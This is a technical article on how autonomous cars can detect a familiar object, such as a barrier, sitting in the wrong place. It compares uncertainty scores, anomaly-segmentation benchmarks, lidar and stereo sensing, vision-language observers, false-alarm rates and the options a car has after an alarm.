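Counting errors on fences and walls as well would help only a little in detecting the barrier. The network uses images 512 pixels wide, in which a distant barrier is only a few pixels high, and the blur extends over 10 pixels. Once the barrier is large enough not to be blurred away, its steady growth in the image is easy to predict, so it adds little error.

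### Uncertainty and density

The simplest uncertainty score for a pixel is one minus the highest class probability. A softmax classifier labelled the unfamiliar grey barrier as road with a probability of 99.1%, so the barrier's score is only 0.009, the same as for clean asphalt.

Other methods try to measure how much the training data supports an answer. A developer can train several networks and compare their outputs, or run one network several times with different neurons randomly switched off. If the outputs disagree about the barrier, the uncertainty is high. Both methods need several times as much computation for each frame as a single run of one network.

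*Evidential* networks need only one run. For each of $K$ classes, the network outputs a number $\kappa_k$ that represents the evidence for that class, and the uncertainty is

$$u = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \kappa_k}.$$

With three classes, values of 98, 1 and 1 give an uncertainty of 0.03, while values of 1.2, 1 and 1 give 0.94. An evidential network can therefore indicate that an object matches no class, which softmax cannot. But if its training data contained thousands of roadside barriers labelled "fence", it would probably output high evidence for "fence" for this barrier too.

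One branch of Schmidt and colleagues' framework uses evidential networks to mark unknown objects pixel by pixel. The other branch gives the whole image a single score to detect changes such as fog or an unfamiliar country. It averages the network's internal features over all positions in the image and measures how densely the training images cluster around the result. One version uses the distance to the 50th-nearest training image, and another fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the training images.

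They trained on Cityscapes and tested whether the second branch could tell when an image came from elsewhere. The table gives its *false-positive rate at 95% detection* (FPR95), the share of ordinary images that trigger an alarm when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unusual ones. Lower is better. For comparison, the last two columns give the FPR95 for two evidential networks, U3HS and Prior2Former, with each network's pixel uncertainties averaged over the image.

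| Unusual images | Density, Gaussian mixture | Averaged uncertainty, U3HS | Averaged uncertainty, Prior2Former |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian roads | 0.79% | 99.67% | 93.96% |
| A2D2, another German dataset | 0.59% | 97.51% | 100.00% |
| Real fog, rain, snow and night | 0.33% | 97.90% | 99.93% |
| Cityscapes with simulated rain | 4.53% | 97.11% | 97.90% |
| Cityscapes with simulated fog | 64.11% | 95.08% | 89.83% |

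Averaged uncertainty did not help to recognise unfamiliar scenes here. U3HS's average uncertainty even tended to be lower on Indian roads than on the European roads it was trained on. Schmidt and colleagues explain that averaging hides where in the image the uncertainty lies, and that these networks are sensitive to small unknown objects rather than to changes across the whole scene.

The density scores are impressive except for fog, but they may partly reflect differences between cameras. The detector separated A2D2 from Cityscapes as easily as it separated the Indian roads, although A2D2 also shows German streets. In the fog tests, the false-positive rate fell from 84% in the lightest fog to 7% in the thickest, where an alarm was most useful because segmentation suffered most.

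Schmidt and colleagues then tested both branches together on Lost and Found, a dataset of small obstacles on the road, to which they added simulated fog. For obstacle pixels, U3HS had a false-positive rate of 26.1% in clear weather and 40.8% in the thickest fog, while Prior2Former's rate rose only from 16.8% to 17.6%. The density branch performed worse than it had on Cityscapes. To detect 95% of the images with the thickest fog, it would wrongly flag 47.8% of the clear ones.

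On a dry, sunny day, both branches could miss the barrier. The density branch would treat the scene as an ordinary motorway, because averaging over all positions discards the barrier's place in the lane. The uncertainty branch could miss the barrier because it is a familiar object. Schmidt and colleagues' evidence for this branch consists of the Lost and Found scores and a few pictures in which it detected a frisbee and a bear. Neither the scores nor the pictures test whether it detects a familiar object in the wrong place.

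### Marking the pixels of unknown objects

*Anomaly segmentation* marks the pixels that belong to no known class. Researchers compare methods on a few public benchmarks. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) explains that the anomalies in one part of Fishyscapes are objects such as an aircraft, a cat or a sofa, which match none of the 19 Cityscapes classes. Another part uses images from the Lost and Found dataset. RoadAnomaly contains unusual dangers such as animals and unfamiliar vehicles. SegmentMeIfYouCan has an AnomalyTrack for larger objects anywhere in the scene and an ObstacleTrack for small objects on the road surface.

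The usual measures are FPR95, now counted in pixels, and average precision. To compute average precision, a researcher gradually lowers the alarm threshold until the method has marked every anomalous pixel, and at each step records the precision, which is the share of marked pixels that are anomalous. Average precision summarises these values as a number from 0 to 100.

Average precision matters because anomalies are rare. The lidar test data in *ReinSeg* (2026) contains 193,879,969 measured points, of which 87,499 belong to anomalies. A detector that found 95% of those points with a false-positive rate of 1% would mark about 83,000 points correctly and 1.9 million wrongly, so only about 4% of the points it marked would belong to anomalies.

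The table gives average precision, then FPR95, for four recent methods compared in *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026). LARAD is also the name of their own method.

| Benchmark | LARAD (2026) | PixOOD (2026) | UEM (2025) | OoDDINO (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnomalyTrack | 96.6 / 2.5% | 68.9 / 54.3% | 95.6 / 4.7% | 85.6 / 7.7% |
| ObstacleTrack | 90.6 / 0.07% | 88.9 / 0.30% | 94.4 / 0.10% | 94.5 / 0.05% |
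| RoadAnomaly | 94.1 / 4.0% | 96.4 / 4.3% | 92.9 / 9.0% | 87.1 / 4.8% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 77.8 / 11.6% | 93.6 / 0.5% | – | – |
| Fishyscapes Static | 98.0 / 0.04% | – | – | – |

These are very good scores. In 2022, a leading method called PEBAL had an average precision of only 5 on ObstacleTrack. But PixOOD, which leads on two benchmarks, has a false-positive rate of 54% on a third, so a method that does well on one collection of odd objects may do badly on another.

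Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026), in *SAFe*, claim the best result yet on ObstacleTrack. They use large pretrained vision networks to compute features $z$ at each position in an image. They then train a smaller model to estimate how likely those features are for each known class $y$, and add up the results:

$$p(z) = \sum_y p(z \mid y)\, P(y).$$

Here, $P(y)$ is how common the class is in the training data. A low $p(z)$ means the features fit no known class well, so the position gets a high anomaly score. Because neighbouring positions can get very different scores, SAFe averages the scores within each object's outline, which another pretrained model supplies. It then removes alarms from areas that match the words "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" or "sky".

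### A familiar object in the wrong place

SAFe uses the Cityscapes classes, which include "wall" and "fence". If the barrier's features are typical of a fence, the fence term makes $p(z)$ large and the anomaly score low. SAFe also scores each position separately, so a patch of barrier gets roughly the same score whether the barrier is across the lane or beside it, except for any effect of the surroundings that the pretrained features capture.

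*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a method that begins more promisingly, by looking for gaps in the road surface, which a barrier across the lane should produce. But the method then compares the gap with the names of known classes, and a match with "fence" could stop it from flagging the barrier as an anomaly.

Most anomaly detectors therefore check whether an object is new, which doesn't matter much here. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (2026) gives other examples of familiar objects that mislead a car, such as a stop sign printed on a billboard. It notes that existing pixel and object benchmarks do not directly test whether an object's unusual context makes the car's action inappropriate.

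One possible remedy is to account for where each class normally appears. Breitenstein and colleagues suggest that *class priors*, the expected frequencies of classes, could help detect misplaced objects. In SAFe's formula, a developer could replace $P(y)$ with the frequency of each class at the pixel's position. If fences cover 1% of all pixels but only 0.01% of those directly ahead of the car, the fence term shrinks by a factor of 100 there, and the anomaly score rises.

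But a roadside fence also appears directly ahead when the road bends, so the frequencies would have to depend on position relative to the lane rather than position in the image. The system would then need a correct estimate of the lane.

Mu and colleagues try to teach the difference with examples. They argue that earlier methods suffer from *texture bias* because researchers usually trained them on street scenes with foreign objects pasted in, which taught them to react to unusual surfaces. A traffic cone looks the same in the lane as at the roadside, so such a method may miss it. Mu and colleagues instead cut ordinary background objects out of Cityscapes images and placed them on the road. More than 6,000 images remained after people removed implausible ones, such as those with floating objects.

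Adding these images to the training data raised average precision on RoadAnomaly from 92.1 to 94.1. This is encouraging but indirect evidence, because RoadAnomaly mostly contains unfamiliar objects and Mu and colleagues do not report a separate score for familiar objects in the wrong place. LARAD may also have learned to spot traces of the cutting and pasting, which a real barrier would not have. But LARAD's training images resemble the barrier scene more closely than the other methods' images do, and a developer could make similar images with barriers across lane lines.

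### False alarms

A car that processes 30 frames a second processes 108,000 an hour. If 0.1% of ordinary frames trigger an alarm, the car has 108 false alarms an hour, or one every 33 seconds.

Waiting until several frames in a row trigger an alarm helps less when the cause, such as an odd shadow, stays in view for many frames. If a typical false alarm lasts 10 frames, the 108 frames an hour belong to about 11 separate events, and requiring three frames in a row removes few of them. If the errors were independent, the same requirement would reduce the rate to about one false alarm in 9,000 hours.

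Real barriers across lane lines are far rarer than the detector's false alarms. Suppose a car encounters one such barrier every 100,000 miles. At 60 mph, that distance takes about 1,667 hours, during which the detector would produce about 18,000 false alarms. For half of its alarms to be real, it could produce only one false alarm in that time. Detecting other dangers would improve the ratio, but the detector would need to catch thousands of them for most of its alarms to be useful.

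Benchmarks count pixels rather than events, so their scores don't measure how often a car would brake for nothing. In an image of two million pixels, a false-positive rate of 0.07% amounts to 1,400 pixels, which could form a harmless fringe around a real obstacle or a convincing false obstacle in the middle of the lane. Researchers also calculate FPR95 with the threshold that catches 95% of the anomalies in the test data, but a developer has to choose a threshold before knowing what the car will meet.

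Published failures show that unusual but harmless scenes can easily trigger an alarm. LARAD flagged a carriage and distant mountains. The model in *Conditional Compatibility Learning for Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection* (2026), built to find objects in the wrong context, flagged a tent on the roof of an off-road vehicle. Rooftop tents are common, but the model's training data apparently included too few of them, so even detectors of unfamiliar scenes have gaps in their training data.

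### Detecting anything solid

A car could avoid a barrier it does not recognise by checking whether anything solid stands in its planned path. This check would catch a barrier across lane markings without any training example of that arrangement, because whether the barrier blocks the path is a matter of geometry.

With lidar, the software can estimate the road surface from the measured points and treat any cluster well above it as an obstacle. An object returns fewer points the farther away it is. If neighbouring laser beams are 0.1 degrees apart vertically, they are about 17 centimetres apart at 100 metres, so about six hit a barrier one metre high. A tyre or a plank lying flat might reflect only one beam, or none.

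Radar also measures distance directly, and it works well in rain and darkness. But traditional automotive radar measures height poorly, so an overhead sign or a metal plate in the road can look like an obstacle in the lane. Developers have often handled this by making the software ignore stationary objects, which would include the barrier. An empty plastic barrier may also reflect little of the signal.

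*Stereo vision* uses two cameras side by side. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and the difference $d$, in pixels, gives its distance $Z$:

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}.$$

Here, $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $B$ is the distance between the cameras. For cameras 30 centimetres apart with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the difference is 30 pixels at 20 metres but only 6 pixels at 100 metres. An error of a quarter of a pixel shifts the estimated distance by about 17 centimetres at 20 metres and about 4 metres at 100 metres. That is accurate enough to start braking for a large barrier, but a small object is hard to distinguish from the road surface.

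An *occupancy network* is a neural network that fills in an occupancy grid, and it can do this using only ordinary cameras. It does not need class names, but it can still fail on a solid object that looks unlike those in its training data.

This is the main technical issue in the dispute over camera-only driving, which Tesla favours and Waymo rejects. Supporters of cameras point out that people drive by sight and that roads are built for human eyes. Cameras are cheap, so a company can put them on millions of cars and collect far more data. They also capture colours, signs and lane markings in much finer detail than lidar or radar. Using only cameras avoids conflicts between sensors, such as when radar appears to show an obstacle ahead but the camera correctly shows a bridge overhead.

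Opponents reply that a camera does not measure distance, so the software must infer it. Low sun, darkness and fog can remove the visual information required for this. An unfamiliar appearance can also cause the object detector and the distance estimate to fail together, especially if they share the same network. Lidar measures the distance to a barrier in the same way whether or not a barrier ever appeared in the training data. Human drivers also crash in darkness and fog, so driving by sight is a lower standard than it seems.

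The case for a second type of sensor seems stronger for the barrier, because an independent measurement is most useful when the camera network is confidently wrong. But extra sensors help only if the software uses them well. Waymo's cars hit gates and chains despite having lidar, and in the *Fail2Drive* simulations TransFuser++ missed a large obstacle that was clearly visible in its lidar data. A separate braking rule that works directly on the lidar points would avoid some of these failures, but it would also brake more often for harmless objects such as plastic bags.

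Detecting solid objects is also not enough when a closure consists of widely spaced cones. The gap between two cones may be wide enough for a car, as it was for the seven Waymo cars that drove into a closed lane in the Bay Area in May 2026. A geometric check would find free space there, so the car has to interpret the row of cones as a closed lane to stay out.

### Vision-language models as interpreters

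A vision-language model takes a camera image and a question, such as "Is the lane ahead closed?", and answers in words. Because it can describe relations between objects, it suits the barrier scene better than a list of known classes does. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) defines a semantic anomaly as a case where each object may be common in traffic, but a spatial or functional relation between two of them breaks the normal rules of the scene. The paper proposes SAVANT, a system that examines a scene in four layers, including a street layer that covers lane markings.

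*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a test similar to the barrier scene. The researchers gave an open-vocabulary detector a list of search phrases, including one for a road parapet gradually encroaching on the driving lane. Such a phrase can specify the exact relation between barrier and lane that other detectors miss, but someone has to write it before the car encounters the scene.

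The CODA-LM benchmark tests such models more broadly. Chen, Li and colleagues built it from 9,768 scenes in the CODA dataset and used 500 of them for testing (*Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-driving Corner Cases*, 2024). The models had to describe everything that affects the car, explain an object marked with a red rectangle, and suggest how to drive. GPT-4 scored each answer against a reference text, and the table gives the scores on a scale up to 100.

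| Model | Whole scene | Marked cones | Marked barriers | Driving suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 57.5 | 66.1 | 50.2 | 63.3 |
| CODA-VLM | 55.0 | 86.2 | 78.7 | 58.1 |
| InternVL-V1.5 | 38.4 | 80.3 | 46.9 | 41.2 |
| Gemini-Pro | 25.2 | 69.6 | 45.7 | 27.4 |
| LLaVA1.5-13B | 24.5 | 41.3 | 30.4 | 27.9 |

All five models did worse on barriers than on cones. CODA-VLM did best on both, but Chen and colleagues had fine-tuned it on other images from the same dataset, which gave it a clear advantage. It scored slightly below GPT-4V on the whole-scene and driving tasks, though that comparison may favour GPT-4V because people made the reference texts by correcting GPT-4V's drafts.

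The red rectangle also made the task much easier than it would be while driving. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4V the object's coordinates instead of drawing the rectangle, its average score fell from 56.3 to 12.9. A driving system could draw the rectangle itself, but only after another detector had found the barrier. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4V about the whole scene in plain text, it tended to focus on conspicuous objects and leave out smaller obstacles, so they had it work through a fixed list of categories.

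Some mistakes were more serious than others. GPT-4V called a bollard a traffic cone, which would probably lead to the same driving decision. LLaVA1.5-13B called it a pedestrian crossing, which a car could drive over. The scores are approximate. In a check on 50 examples, GPT-4 ranked pairs of answers in the same order as people did in 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the task.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones probably do better. But CODA-LM mostly tests whether a model can explain unusual objects, so even a perfect score would not show that the model would detect a familiar barrier in the wrong place. GPT-5 did poorly on unexpected objects in everyday photographs, which suggests that newer models can still have this weakness.

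Response time is another limit. Chen and colleagues do not report how long the models took to answer. LARAD, which only marks pixels, takes 0.073 seconds per frame on a powerful graphics card, and a car at 100 km/h travels about two metres in that time. If a language model took two seconds to write its answer, the car would travel 56 metres. That is too slow for a pedestrian who steps into the road, but may be fast enough for a barrier detected from 200 metres away, which the car would take about seven seconds to reach.

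A developer could therefore run a language model as a slower observer beside the ordinary driving software. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) studies this arrangement and compares a vision-language model, Cosmos, with a detector that learns what clean road surfaces look like. On images of damaged roads, the detector produced only a heat map of unusual areas, while Cosmos named the problem and recommended an action. The comparison does not show which is more accurate, because the images of normal and damaged roads came from different cameras, and a detector could learn to tell the cameras apart instead of recognising damage.

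The monitor in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* also considers the car's action. For the barrier, asking whether the car can safely continue along its lane would be more useful than asking whether the scene is unusual. The answer would be yes for the rooftop tent and no for the barrier, so this approach should reduce false alarms if the model understands the scene correctly.

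### What the car can do after an alarm

At 100 km/h, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 64 metres to stop, plus about 14 metres if the system takes half a second to react. Gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared takes about 193 metres. An early alarm therefore leaves room to brake smoothly, but if the alarm comes 60 metres from the obstacle, braking can only reduce the force of the impact.

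The best response depends on how likely the alarm is to be real. Let $p$ be that probability, $L$ the cost of failing to respond to a real danger, and $c$ the cost of responding to a false one. If the response prevents the harm, it is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{c}{c + L}.$$

Suppose a collision does 10,000 units of harm, slowing down for nothing does 1, and stopping for nothing on a motorway does 500, because another car may hit the stopped one from behind. Slowing down is then worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 0.01% chance of being real, and stopping is worthwhile if that chance is more than about 5%. An alarm from the detector with 18,000 false events per barrier has about a 0.006% chance of signalling a barrier, which is too low to justify even slowing down for barriers alone.

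Slowing down is a good first response to a more reliable alarm. At 60 km/h, the braking distance is only 23 metres, and the car has more time to check with its sensors whether the danger is real. But Waymo's cars could slow down for a flooded lane and then drive into it, so a car also needs a rule for when to stop.

A driver-assistance system can warn the driver, who may need several seconds to look up and understand the scene. A robotaxi has to reach a safe state without a driver, and stopping isn't always safe. Koopman and Widen report that San Francisco's emergency responders recorded at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and that the fire department later raised the count to 74. Some robotaxis had stopped because they could not handle a situation safely, and then blocked emergency vehicles. Moving out of the way can also be dangerous. One robotaxi hit a pedestrian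 whom another car had thrown into its path, stopped, lost track of her and then pulled over with her underneath.

The car can also ask remote staff for help. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet*, by Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues, lists the continued need for on-board safety drivers or remote drivers as one reason to doubt that robotaxis are mature. A person looking at the camera image could probably recognise the closed lane quickly and direct the car around it. But if the answer takes 10 seconds, a car at 100 km/h travels 278 metres in that time, so it has to slow down or stop before help arrives.

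Remote help also requires a working connection and enough staff. Koopman and Widen describe robotaxis that became stranded, reportedly because a nearby concert had overloaded the mobile phone network. They ask what would happen if an earthquake cut communications across a city. A single large road closure could cause a smaller version of this problem, because many cars with the same software would reach the barrier and request help at once.
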